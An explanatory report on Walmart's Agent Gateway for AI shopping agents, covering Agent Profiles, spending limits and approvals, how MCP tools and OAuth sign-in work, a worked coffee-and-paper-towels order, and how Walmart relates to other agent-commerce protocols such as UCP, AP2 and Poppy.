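# Walmart's Agent Gateway: How AI Agents Shop for Customers Within Spending Limits

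## What Walmart announced, and how AI agents shopped there before

The Walmart Agent Gateway is a direct machine connection that lets approved AI agents search for products, place orders and track purchases at Walmart, the American retailer, and at Sam's Club, its chain of membership warehouses. Walmart announced it on 21 October 2026 in a newsroom post, *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). The gateway came with Agent Profiles, which give each agent a separate identity inside a customer's Walmart account, with its own permissions and order history. It also came with agent terms that AI agents must follow on Walmart's sites. Walmart will block agents that break these terms.

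Walmart's post said that shopping with an agent "won't be for everyone" and that the company aimed to make the experience trustworthy for people who do want it, according to *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026). The post therefore emphasized controls. A customer can have the agent ask before every purchase or let it buy up to a spending limit, and the agent never receives the card number. *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the Gateway and the terms cover Walmart's own websites and its marketplace, where outside sellers list their goods. Most press coverage, including *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026), contrasted the news with Amazon's efforts to keep such agents out.

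### AI agents and browser agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as finding and buying a product. AFP's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (The Straits Times, 2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, which only answer questions.

Some cases are borderline. A standing order for laundry detergent buys things without asking anyone, but it is not an agent because it repeats one instruction and chooses nothing. A chatbot that recommends a mattress and shows a "buy" button is harder to classify. It has done a multi-step search, but the person picks the mattress and presses the button. Giving the same chatbot permission to choose the mattress and place the order makes it an agent in the full sense, even if the underlying model is the same, and raises questions about limits, mistakes and blame.

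A browser agent, such as Comet from the startup Perplexity, is an AI agent that uses a website as a person would, by reading pages, clicking and typing. The term describes how an agent accesses a store, so the same agent can be a browser agent at one retailer and use a direct connection at another. Walmart's direct connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard first released by Anthropic for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Under MCP, a company offers a set of operations, such as product search, and the model calls them directly instead of looking for the search box on a page.

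### The two problems Walmart named

Agents were shopping at Walmart before the Gateway existed, and Walmart named two things wrong with how they did it.

The first was the login. An agent signed in with the customer's own credentials, so Walmart's systems could not distinguish it from the customer. All orders went into one history that did not show who had placed each one. If a household received two unexpected cases of sparkling water, the order history would show when they were ordered, but not whether a person had ordered them or an agent had misread the shopping list. The household would need to know which had happened to decide whether to return the water, correct the agent, or talk to a family member.

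Sharing a password also gives an agent full access to the customer's account. An agent given the login to buy milk can use it to buy a television, and the customer's surest way to end that access is to change the password.

The second problem was that browser agents had to browse, click and sign in on a website built for people. Rijo reported that Walmart called this "slow and error-prone" and said agents may get stuck. An agent must find the search box, read the results, open a product page, pick a size, choose delivery or pickup and check out, and even a small chance of error at each step adds up. If a purchase takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, it completes only about two-thirds of its purchases (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). These figures are illustrative, and Walmart published no failure rate.

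These problems could be addressed separately. A retailer could give a browser agent its own login but still have it click through pages, or build a fast connection that still used the customer's password. Walmart addresses them together by automatically creating an Agent Profile the first time an agent shops through the Gateway. So an agent that signs in with the customer's password outside the Gateway presumably still leaves its orders mixed in with the customer's own.

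### Walmart's earlier AI partnerships

Walmart had been thinking about other companies' agents for well over a year. In a statement of 29 May 2025, *Inside Walmart's Strategy for Building an Agentic Future*, Walmart (2025) compared shopping with an agent to a sophisticated web search with automated buying. In Walmart's view, customers still had to train their agents by telling them about budgets, brands, sizes and preferred stores and correcting them over time. Retailers and AI companies also had to build "bridges" so that a customer's agent could tell the retailer's own agents what the shopper needed. Walmart wrote that it was weighing which actions an agent could take alone and which needed a person's approval. These ideas resemble the Gateway and its approval settings, though Walmart gave no date for either.

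Walmart began with its own assistant, Sparky, which it launched in its app in June 2025. *The Future of Shopping Is Agentic. Meet Sparky* (2025) introduced it. Sparky found items, summarized reviews and made suggestions for occasions such as a party or a day at the beach, and Walmart promised that it would later reorder household essentials automatically. By March 2026, Sparky was at least offering to reorder them. In the transcript of Walmart's *Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026* (2026), Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of AI and product design, gave investors the example of a household that replaces its detergent every 56 days. On day 53, Sparky asks whether to add some to the cart.

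Sparky is Walmart's own assistant, however, and a customer who wants to compare Walmart with its competitors has reason to prefer another company's. In July 2025, Walmart was undecided about whether to let outside assistants in. Working with a particular AI operator would "depend on the economics and the business model and the relationships", according to a remark that Del Rey (2025) reported in *Fortune*.

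Walmart's first big outside partner was OpenAI. On 14 October 2025 Walmart (2025) announced that customers would soon be able to buy its goods in ChatGPT through Instant Checkout, a feature OpenAI had launched the month before. A user could ask for the best mattress under $1,000, for example, and buy one of the suggestions without leaving the chat, as CBS News explained in *Walmart partners with OpenAI so shoppers can buy things directly in ChatGPT*. Customers mostly searched Walmart's app for groceries, with bananas, bread, milk and eggs at the top, but Danker told the investors that the two best sellers in ChatGPT were vitamin and protein supplements. He guessed that these purchases grew out of conversations about health that had not begun as shopping.

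Instant Checkout at Walmart lasted about half a year. On 4 March 2026 Danker called it "a very temporary moment in time" and said it would be gone within a month. On 24 March a new Walmart app, powered by Sparky, appeared inside ChatGPT. According to Retail Dive, shoppers who found a product in the chat now moved into a Walmart environment with account linking, loyalty benefits and payment. The Paypers reported that paying ChatGPT subscribers got the app first and that free users would follow later in the spring. OpenAI let merchants use their own checkouts because it had concluded that its first version was not flexible enough. Walmart's reason for the change was weak sales inside the chat, which Danker described to WIRED in remarks that Axios repeated in *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

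With Google, Walmart chose the second design from the start. On 11 January 2026, the two companies announced plans for Walmart shopping within Gemini, Google's assistant, using the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared set of rules for this kind of selling (Walmart, 2026). Customers who linked their accounts would get recommendations based on their past online and in-store purchases, and could combine a Gemini order with items already in their Walmart cart. John Furner, who was about to become chief executive of the whole company, called the move from search to "agent-led commerce" the next great evolution in retail. Danker described a window inside Gemini where Walmart's own agent would take over and help complete the purchase, Constellation Research reported in *Walmart's agentic commerce vision*. In late March, Walmart was still working to put Sparky into Gemini. By 21 October, it listed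 Gemini and ChatGPT among the places where it already sold.

Muse, a personal agent from Meta, was also on that list. A personal agent works across a user's accounts and apps. Meta had launched Muse in the United States and Canada in September 2026, and AFP, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported that it had been downloaded more than 10 million times by the day of Walmart's announcement. Walmart gave few details about what its existing link with Muse could do. A fuller version of the link came a month later, through the Gateway.

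In both ChatGPT and Gemini, as Walmart described them, a person does the shopping. Once the customer taps a product, Sparky decides which items to show and in what order, and the customer decides what to buy. Danker, Walmart's head of AI, insisted on this in March and wanted a separate name, "robotic commerce", for letting a computer do the shopping. He expected that to suit chores such as buying the weekly butter and not much else, because people like to shop. The Gateway allows it, so an outside agent with a spending limit can choose an item and place the order while its owner is asleep. This doesn't contradict Danker, since a customer can limit an agent to buying butter, but Walmart was now building for a kind of shopping he had played down seven months before.

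### What was live in October, and what launched in November

On 21 October, the Gateway was open only as a beta for companies and developers, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026). Rijo found a page on Walmart.com that invited agent builders to request access to an early, invitation-only program. Agent Profiles did not exist yet, so ordinary customers had no new setting to switch on.

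*Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a Reuters story on KSL, reported that Walmart had launched a platform that lets assistants "such as" ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse connect directly and complete purchases. Given the invitations and the missing profiles, those three are probably intended users rather than connections already running. The story also quoted David Bellinger, an analyst at the bank Mizuho, who thought the tools lent some confidence to agent purchases but still called the process "experimental".

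Walmart promised to launch Agent Profiles "in the next month" for all account holders, including those without Walmart+, its paid membership. The phrase could mean by 21 November or at some point in November, and Reuters understood it to mean some point in November.

On 16 November, the Chinese business site Huxiu still described Agent Profiles as something Walmart was preparing, in *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026). This is weak evidence that the profiles had not yet launched, because an analysis written from abroad may have repeated the October plan. On 24 November, three days before Black Friday, Walmart announced that customers could now use Muse to shop its holiday deals through the Gateway. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) reports that Walmart presented finding a product and buying it as "one experience".

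The customer opens the Muse app, signs in to Walmart, returns to Muse and asks for something. Muse passes the request to Walmart, which sends back matching products and helps fill a cart. According to a Ukrainian account, *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart* (Сизов, 2026), customers can also set spending limits, require approval, review the orders Muse has placed and delete the agent's profile at any time.

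Those are the functions Walmart had promised for Agent Profiles. *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), from the news-summary site AiSeek, also relays a report from The Verge that Muse makes its purchases through these profiles. A secondhand summary would be weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with Walmart's own design, in which an agent's first use of the Gateway creates its profile. Agent Profiles were therefore probably working with Muse by 24 November. They may have launched some days earlier, since Walmart does not seem to have given them a separate launch date. If they launched on 24 November, Walmart missed its deadline by three days on a strict reading of its promise but met it on a looser one.

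As of early December 2026, Muse is the only agent with good evidence that customers use it to shop through the Gateway. ChatGPT and Gemini have their own arrangements based on Sparky, and it is unconfirmed whether either has also joined the Gateway. Walmart plans to open the connection to more developers and AI platforms, according to Сизов.

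## How the Agent Gateway connects an outside agent to Walmart's store

When a customer asks Muse for paper towels, Muse has to turn that into a request Walmart's computers can carry out and get back an answer it can use. MCP is a common format for such requests and answers. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), and the current version came out on 28 July 2026.

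The Gateway probably uses MCP, a well-documented protocol, but this is unconfirmed. The claim comes from press coverage, and Walmart's own summary of its announcement doesn't mention a protocol. eWeek's *Walmart's Simplifying Shopping & Operations With AI 'Super Agents'* reported in 2025 that Walmart was adopting MCP to link its own agents, which is circumstantial support. A company that already runs MCP internally can extend it to outsiders with fairly little extra work, but it doesn't have to.

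### How an agent uses a store's tools

An MCP server is a program through which a company offers its services, and the Gateway would be Walmart's MCP server. An MCP client is the part of the agent's app that communicates with the server. The language model determines what to request, and the client sends the request.

The server offers a set of tools, each of which is a single operation that a model can run, such as a product search. The server sends the list of tools when the client asks for it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers them, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. The schema lists the tool's inputs, gives the type of each (such as text or a number) and marks the required ones. A product search might require search words as text and accept a maximum price as a number. If a model sent the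 word "cheap" as the maximum price, the server should reject the request.

To use a tool, the client sends the tool's name and the inputs. The server runs the operation and returns a result, which can be plain text or structured data. In structured data, every value has a label. On a web page, a "12" beside a pack of paper towels might be the number of rolls, the price or the number of reviews, and a browser agent has to work out which from the layout. With structured data, the agent receives the 12 with a label such as "roll count".

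When a tool fails, the server can return an error message that helps the model correct the request and try again. In the specification's example, a travel booking has a departure date in the past. The server replies that the date must be in the future and includes today's date.

Until July, an MCP server could keep a session open and keep a record of what a client had been doing. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the new version had dropped sessions, so each request now stands alone and any of a company's machines can answer it. But a shopping cart has to outlast a single request. The specification suggests that the server give each cart an identifier, which the model repeats in every later call. The server should also check each time that the caller has permission to use the cart, so that knowing the identifier isn't enough to open it.

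The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that apps ask for confirmation before they act. These are things developers "should" do, whereas servers "must" check their inputs and control access. A store can therefore let customers waive the confirmation, and a customer who sets a spending limit at Walmart waives it for purchases below that limit.

### Signing in without giving the agent a password

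A server can let anyone search its catalogue, but it has to identify the customer's account before it can place an order. MCP handles this with OAuth, an established standard that lets one program use a person's account with another company. Besides the customer, the agent and the MCP server, OAuth involves an authorization server, which signs the customer in and issues credentials to the agent. One company can run both servers. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer who inspects the passports.

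Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the sequence, which in simplified form is:

1. The agent contacts the MCP server without credentials. The server refuses the request and points the agent to the authorization server.
2. The agent opens the authorization server's sign-in page in a browser. The customer signs in there and approves the permissions that the agent has requested.
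3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent's app with a one-time code.
4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that represents the customer's permission.
5. The agent attaches the token to every later request, and the MCP server checks it before answering.

The customer types the password only in step 2, on a page that the agent's maker does not run. The agent therefore acts for the customer "without ever holding that user's password", in the words of WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software. But a browser agent that controls the window where the customer types could in principle read the password, and OAuth does not prevent this.

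A thief who intercepted the one-time code in step 3 might try to exchange it for a token. To prevent this, the agent makes up a secret before step 2 and sends the authorization server a scrambled version of it. In step 4, the agent has to send the original secret, which the thief doesn't have.

The token also gives the agent much less access than a password would. It works at only one MCP server, so a token for Walmart would be useless at another shop. It carries scopes, which are the permissions the customer granted. If the token covers searching but not ordering, the server refuses the agent's attempt to order and returns the name of the missing permission, which the agent can then ask the customer to grant. The server may also leave the ordering tool off the list it shows this agent.

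Walmart's description of its sign-in fits this pattern. Rijo reported that the customer starts in the agent's app and then links the new Agent Profile by signing in to Walmart. Muse users also leave the app to sign in and then return. These steps are good evidence that Walmart delegates access in roughly this way, though systems other than OAuth could produce them.

### What an agent can do and see at Walmart

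An approved agent can use the Gateway to search for products, place orders and track them, and, according to Huxiu, to fill a cart. Customers can use Walmart's returns process when an agent gets an order wrong.

EconoTimes reported that agents see the same prices as people and that Walmart shows any applicable offers and fees before the purchase. "The same prices" probably means that an agent gets the price its customer would get for the same item from the same seller, at the same moment and delivery address. Customers can check this by opening the product page while the agent is shopping.

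Price parity in this sense is a fairly narrow promise, because a store could keep it and still charge two neighbors different prices for the same coffee, as long as each neighbor's agent saw that neighbor's price. Walmart also rules that out with its slogan, "We price products, not people", which repeats an older commitment. Fortune's *Walmart CEO says that the retail giant and its AI shopping assistant* (2026), published in September, reported the chief executive's statement that neither Walmart nor Sparky used personal information to set prices.

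Neither promise guarantees a low bill. An agent can pay the same prices as a person would and still spend more than the customer wanted, by choosing the more expensive of two suitable coffees or paying extra for fast delivery. Fees are displayed before the purchase, but the customer may not see them in time. An agent that asks for approval can pass them on, but if it buys within a spending limit while the customer is asleep, the customer learns about the delivery fee only from the order.

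Walmart also says that agents may be able to find a customer's familiar items without access to the broader shopping history. For example, an agent could request the customer's usual coffee, and Walmart's computers could search past orders and return that one product without revealing what else the household buys.

The privacy this gives depends on how many questions the agent can ask. An agent that asked for the customer's usual coffee, diapers, allergy pills and so on through a few hundred categories could piece together much of the history that Walmart had withheld. MCP servers must limit how often a client calls their tools, which slows this down, but an agent could spread its questions over months. A stricter design would return a familiar item only when the customer had asked for one, but Walmart's server can't easily check this because it receives only the agent's request, not the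 conversation behind it.

Walmart also receives information through the connection. Because the customer has signed in, Walmart knows whose agent is shopping, what it searched for and what it bought, but not necessarily why. Greg Buzek, who heads the retail research firm IHL Group, was discussing Amazon when he pointed out that a retailer selling through Muse might not learn why a shopper chose a particular product, according to an article that Huxiu republished. Walmart's signed-in connection solves part of this problem by identifying the shopper, but the comparison with other brands can still take place entirely inside Muse.

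An agent might also tell Walmart too much. A customer who mentions surgery while asking for soft foods may not want the surgery to appear in a product search. The MCP specification recommends that apps show users a tool's inputs before sending them, partly to catch such leaks. Few people would want to read every search, so in practice, keeping these details private depends largely on the agent.

### An example: coffee and paper towels

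Suppose a customer has linked an agent to Walmart and tells it to "reorder my usual coffee and add paper towels under $20". Walmart has not published its tool names, so this example uses invented tools, products and prices. The cart tools follow an example in the Model Context Protocol specification.

1. The client asks for the list of tools. The server returns `find_usual_item`, `search_products`, `create_basket`, `add_item`, `review_order`, `place_order` and `track_order`, with a description and an input schema for each.
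2. The model calls `find_usual_item` with the word "coffee". The server returns a 24-ounce bag of medium roast at $14.50, in stock, with its product number.
3. The model calls `search_products` with the words "paper towels" and a maximum price of 20. The server returns a pack of 6 rolls for $11 and a pack of 12 for $19. The model chooses the 12-pack, which costs less per roll.
4. The model calls `create_basket` and gets a basket number. It then calls `add_item` twice, giving the basket number and a product number each time.
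5. The model calls `review_order`. The server returns both prices, a delivery fee of $5, a total of $38.50 before tax and a delivery time of tomorrow morning.
6. The model calls `place_order`. The server replies that it first needs the customer's approval. The app shows the customer the total, the customer taps "yes", and the client sends the call again with the answer attached.
7. The server returns an order number. The next morning, the model calls `track_order` with that number and tells the customer when to expect the delivery.

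The pause in step 6 is a standard part of the current protocol. A server can pause any call to ask for confirmation or a missing detail, and Walmart may want confirmation even for some orders within the spending limit.

Even when every call works, the agent has to interpret the request. "Under $20" most likely applies to the paper towels alone, but the customer could have meant the whole order. The limit could also include tax, which at a rate of 8% would bring the $19 pack to $20.52. The input schema requires a number in the maximum-price field, and the server applies that number whether or not it is what the customer meant. "My usual coffee" is just as uncertain in a household where one person drinks decaf.

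### The same order through a browser

A browser agent given the same request uses Walmart's website with the customer signed in. It opens the order history, scrolls to the coffee and adds it to the cart. Then it searches for "paper towels", reads the prices, chooses a pack size, opens the cart, picks a delivery time and places the order. It also sees the other purchases listed around the coffee, so the customer loses the privacy that Walmart promises for familiar items.

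The table shows how some common troubles would affect each route. These are expectations from how the routes work and not test results.

| Trouble | Browser agent | Direct connection |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart changes its page layout | The agent may miss a button or press the wrong one. | Nothing changes, because the agent never loads the page. If Walmart changes a tool, the agent has to fetch the new list. |
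| A pop-up covers the page | The agent has to close it, and may accept an offer by mistake. | There are no pop-ups. The server can still pause a call to ask a question. |
| The product comes in several sizes | The agent may leave the page's preselected size in place. | Each size can have its own product number, but the agent may still pick the wrong one. |
| The item is out of stock | The agent may overlook the notice or click on a suggested replacement. | The server can return a clear error. The agent still has to decide whether to substitute. |
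| The agent comes back to an old cart | The website may have kept the cart, with changed prices. | The basket number may have expired, so the agent has to start again. |

The direct connection helps most with the layout and the pop-ups, which are problems of using a page, and less with sizes. If the model asks for 6 rolls when the customer wanted 12, the request is still valid, so the server would normally accept it. The product data can also be wrong. A seller who lists a 6-pack as a 12-pack will mislead an agent on either route, though a browser agent might notice the mistake in the photograph. This could matter on Walmart's marketplace, where outside sellers supply the listings. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) includes research showing that only 15% of merchants have product data ready for agents to read. That figure covers merchants in general, and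 Walmart may well hold its sellers to a higher standard.

Fewer steps should mean fewer mistakes. The coffee order takes seven calls up to the point of purchase. At the illustrative success rate of 98% per step, all seven would succeed about 87% of the time (0.98^7 ≈ 0.87), compared with about two-thirds of the time for a 20-step browser purchase. The real difference could be larger, because clear error messages let the agent recover, or smaller, because a good browser agent also notices and corrects its mistakes.

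On the direct route, the connection could drop just after Walmart accepts an order but before the confirmation arrives. The agent would then have no record of whether the order went through. If it tried again, the customer could get and pay for two bags of coffee, unless the server checks the basket number and rejects a second order for the same basket. A browser agent can have the same problem when a page freezes after the last click, but it can check the order history. An agent on the Gateway would need a tool to do the same.

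The browser's main advantage is that it works at many more shops. A browser agent can attempt almost anything a person can do on a website, such as adding a gift message, at any shop that doesn't block it. An agent with a direct connection can do only what the retailer's tools allow, and only at retailers that have built such a connection and let the agent use it. Like Walmart, Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, required an invitation during the early period of its own MCP server for shopping agents. For now, an agent that shops widely will probably need both methods, choosing the direct connection first wherever one is available.

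### Who can connect, and what ChatGPT and Gemini use

The Gateway's beta is invitation-only, so shoppers can choose only from agents that Walmart has admitted. A programmer who built an agent at home could presumably request access as a developer, but Walmart may not grant it.

MCP can support a closed system like this or a more open one. For an invitation-only program, a company can register each agent in advance and give it an identifier. In a more open system, an agent can use a web address as its identifier, and the authorization server looks up the agent's details there, so the two companies need no earlier contact. MCP's maintainers now favor this method over an older form of automatic registration. By adopting it, Walmart could open the Gateway to many more agents without changing how they call its tools.

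The connections with ChatGPT and Gemini appear to be separate from the Gateway. Walmart's October post listed them, along with its earlier link to Muse, among the places where it already sold, and presented the Gateway as new. In ChatGPT and Gemini, Walmart's own agent or app takes over once the shopper has found a product, whereas on the Gateway the outside agent keeps control and calls Walmart's tools until it has placed the order.

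Muse now uses the Gateway, and ChatGPT and Gemini could also use it while keeping their existing connections to Walmart. ChatGPT might open Walmart's app for someone who wants to browse for a mattress, and use the Gateway to reorder coffee in the background. Gemini's existing connection runs on the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google developed with Walmart and other retailers. RetailWire reported that the protocol lets retailers put their own offers and loyalty messages into the conversation and keep control of the customer relationship.

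## How Walmart's choice of MCP relates to other agent-commerce protocols

MCP is a general-purpose standard that developers use to connect models to calendars and databases as well as shops. It has no rules about what a cart should contain, how to refund an order or who may charge a card. Agent-commerce protocols cover those things by giving agents, shops and payment firms shared rules for product search, checkout, payment or identity.

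Most other agent-commerce protocols do jobs that MCP doesn't cover, and Walmart has used or backed several of them. For the most part, then, Walmart isn't rejecting the others by using MCP.

### Four jobs a protocol can do

When an agent orders coffee and paper towels, the purchase can involve four separate jobs, and a protocol can handle one without handling the others. The agent has to send requests that the shop's computers can carry out. It has to complete a checkout, with a delivery address and a final total. Somebody has to show that the customer authorized the payment. The shop may also want proof that the program calling itself Muse really is Muse.

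MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A) are both protocols for connecting software, but A2A carries messages between two agents, such as a customer's agent and a retailer's. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and it is now a Linux Foundation project. A retailer could offer both protocols.

Two competing protocols handle checkout. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) on 29 September 2025, together with Instant Checkout in ChatGPT. Google followed on 11 January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which it developed with Shopify, Etsy, Target, Walmart and others. UCP covers more of the shopping trip, from finding a product to support after the sale. *Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)*, Sienna's short summary for developers, says that under ACP the shop remains the merchant of record, the business that sells the goods and answers for the order. The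 shop also decides which products agents can sell.

ACP also handles payment tokens. A payment token is a string of characters that stands in for a card number. Stripe's version works only at one shop, up to a set amount and until a set time, which limits what a thief could do with a stolen token. The agent passes the token to the shop, which charges it through its payment company. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, also gives agents tokens instead of card numbers and ties each token to a registered agent. Walmart uses a simpler method to keep the card number from the agent, which is to charge a card on file.

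Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to prove that a customer authorized a payment. It launched in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 merchants and financial institutions (Brandom, 2025, *Google launches new protocol for agent-driven purchases*). AP2 complements UCP by supplying proof of authorization for the checkouts that UCP runs.

Visa and Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, launched the Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) in October 2025 to prove which agent is calling. The agent's maker registers a public key, and the agent signs each request with the matching secret key. The shop looks up the public key and checks the signature. Because the signature covers the shop's address and the time, a thief who copied it couldn't use it at another shop or on another day. Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and Worldpay had adopted TAP by June 2026, when Visa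 connected its network to ChatGPT so that agents could buy from about 175 million merchants, according to Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*.

ACP's position has been less certain since OpenAI and Walmart moved away from the first version of Instant Checkout. The protocol still exists, but it is unclear how many shops use it for complete purchases.

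### What a signed purchase authorization contains

AP2 calls its signed authorizations mandates. The customer's phone signs each one with a private key, a secret number stored in a protected part of the device. To sign a mandate, the phone computes a short code from the mandate's text and the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key produced the code and that the text hasn't changed since. If an agent changed "12 rolls" to "24 rolls" after the customer signed, the check would fail.

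Suppose an agent has filled a cart with $14.50 of coffee and $19 of paper towels at an invented shop that supports AP2. Delivery costs $5, and tax at 8% on the goods adds $2.68, for a total of $41.18. In the version of AP2 that Google first published, the order would go roughly like this:

1. The shop writes out the final cart, with the products, the delivery address, the total, any refund conditions and a token for the card. It signs this record, which commits it to selling those goods at that price.
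2. The agent passes the record to the customer's phone, which displays it on a trusted screen that the agent can't alter.
3. The customer approves it with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone adds the customer's signature. The record is now a cart mandate.
4. The agent returns the cart mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the customer's signature is valid and that the cart is the one it offered.
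5. The card network and the customer's bank receive a shorter payment mandate with the charge. It tells them that an AI agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

AP2 has another record, the intent mandate, for purchases made when the customer isn't available to sign the cart. For example, a customer might sign permission to buy one 24-ounce bag of medium roast for less than $12 before Friday. The mandate lists the goods the agent may buy, the payment methods it may use and an expiry time, along with the agent's written account of what the customer asked for. If the price falls to $11.80 on Thursday, the agent presents the mandate and the shop compares it with the order. If the shop is unsure whether the order fits, it can ask the customer to come back and confirm.

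An intent mandate is more useful when it is precise. A shop can easily check a product number, a maximum price and a date, but "something nice for my sister under $50" would permit almost anything in the store under that price. The agent's written account of the request helps because the customer can catch a misreading before signing.

The signed records remain after the sale. If the customer denies having placed the order, the shop can produce a cart with the customer's signature. The customer can use the shop's signature on the same cart to prove that the order was for 12 rolls if only 6 arrive. The cart mandate also shows if the agent chose the wrong size and the customer approved it, though it doesn't decide who should bear the cost. It can't show whether the customer read the screen, or whether someone else, such as the customer's teenage child, typed the PIN.

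Walmart has not said whether it accepts or produces mandates. Under Agent Profiles, Walmart can tell from its own records which agent placed an order and what the customer had allowed. That may be enough for most disputes between Walmart and a customer, since Walmart runs the store, the account and the checkout. But a bank would have to rely on the records Walmart supplied, while it could check the signatures on a mandate itself. Mandates are probably most useful to an agent that buys from many small shops that have no history with the agent or the customer.

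### The two protocols launched in October 2026

There is good evidence for only two agent-commerce protocol launches between May and October 2026, both on 6 October, though by one count there were four. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison by the independent site poppy.md, covers seven agent protocols and dates only those two to that period. It wasn't meant to be complete, so there may be others.

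The better-known of the two is the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. Its creators are Meta and Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for businesses. Walmart was a launch partner, along with Genesys, Instinct, NiCE, Rocket, Shopify and Stripe. Sierra published a draft on 9 October and named 35 more design partners, who help develop and test the protocol.

Poppy's job is separate from the four above. It establishes what a particular customer has allowed an agent to do at a particular company, adding options between blocking the agent and giving it full access to the customer's account. In an example on the Personal Agent Protocol site, a hotel lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations only after the customer signs in, and takes bookings only with the customer's approval.

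A company that adopts Poppy publishes a `poppy.json` file at a fixed address on its website. The agent reads the file to learn how to sign in, which permissions it can request and whether to use the company's website, its APIs or the company's own agent. The agent can begin as a guest and check stock or a returns policy. When it needs access to the customer's account, the customer signs in through OAuth, much as with MCP. A single session covers all three routes, so an agent that is only allowed to view orders through one route can't change them by switching to the website.

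Companies can also let an agent sign in with the customer's email and password. This requires the customer to share a password, which Walmart named as a problem, but companies can limit what an agent may do after signing in this way.

The October draft offered customers a choice between read-only and write access. Version 1.0, announced on 13 November, gives an example with separate permissions for viewing orders, changing orders and managing saved addresses, so a customer could let an agent track a parcel without letting it send the parcel back. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, shows that the file can also warn when a permission allows changes that can't be undone.

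Sierra reported fast adoption of Poppy, with more than 100 design partners by mid-November. It said that by then every Shopify store published a Poppy file automatically, and Muse looked for such a file first at every site it visited. On 17 November, PyTorchKR checked three Shopify stores and Mercury, a financial technology company, and found that all four files followed version 0.4. An agent built only for version 1.0, which is incompatible with 0.4, couldn't have used them. Sierra also listed the lender Synchrony among the companies using Poppy, though it wrote that Synchrony was still exploring the idea. Mercury and Turkish Airlines had working services. Turkish Airlines passengers could have an agent look up fares and bookings, but still had to leave the conversation to complete a purchase.

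The other protocol is the Personal Agent Consent & Trust Protocol (PACT). It comes from Decagon, which also makes customer-service agents, and Instinct, a startup with its own personal agent. PACT covers an agent's identity and the customer's permission when one agent deals with another, so it competes directly with Poppy. That competition may already be over, since Instinct was a launch partner of both protocols and Decagon has joined Poppy's working group. poppy.md describes PACT as material for that group "rather than a rival, at least on paper". There is no good evidence that any shop uses PACT by itself.

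Visa's TAP can show a shop that the caller is Muse, and Poppy can show which customer sent Muse and what it may do there. A careful shop could want both, so Dina's description of TAP as a rival to Poppy seems too strong. Dina also noted that Stripe and Shopify had joined both. Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI became design partners of Poppy on 9 October, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026).

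Poppy also can't yet replace AP2 or ACP's payment tokens. Signed approvals and payments tied to them were still on its list of future work in November. If Poppy adds them, its overlap with the payment protocols will grow.

### Did Walmart choose MCP over the others?

The claim that Walmart chose MCP is based on press reports that the Gateway is an MCP server, such as *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (Сизов, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch. The table shows Walmart's position on the other protocols.

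| Protocol | Main sponsors | Launched | Job | Walmart's connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic | November 2024 | Connects agents to tools | Probably runs the Gateway |
| A2A | Google, now the Linux Foundation | April 2025 | Carries messages between agents | None confirmed |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | April 2025 | Issues payment tokens to registered agents | None confirmed |
| AP2 | Google | September 2025 | Proves that a customer authorized a payment | None confirmed |
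| ACP | OpenAI, Stripe | September 2025 | Runs a checkout and passes payment tokens | Developed alongside Instant Checkout, which Walmart left in March 2026 |
| TAP | Visa, Cloudflare | October 2025 | Proves which agent is calling | None confirmed |
| UCP | Google, Shopify, retailers | January 2026 | Runs shopping from search to after-sale support | Co-developer; used for Walmart's shopping in Gemini |
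| Poppy | Sierra, Meta | October 2026 | Signs agents in and sets their permissions | Launch partner |
| PACT | Decagon, Instinct | October 2026 | Establishes an agent's identity and permissions | None confirmed |

Walmart was therefore involved with at least three of these protocols in the autumn of 2026, and it backed Poppy 15 days before it announced the Gateway. It does not appear to have settled on MCP and rejected the rest.

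MCP and UCP can also work together. UCP defines the steps of a purchase, such as creating or completing a checkout, separately from how the messages are sent. Its specification has versions for ordinary web interfaces and for MCP, so Walmart could offer UCP's standard checkout as a set of tools on its MCP server. An agent built for UCP would then already support the format of a Walmart cart. If Walmart designed its own tools instead, the agent would have to rely on Walmart's descriptions of them. Nobody outside the beta seems to have reported which kind the Gateway uses, but an approved developer could probably find out by requesting the list of tools.

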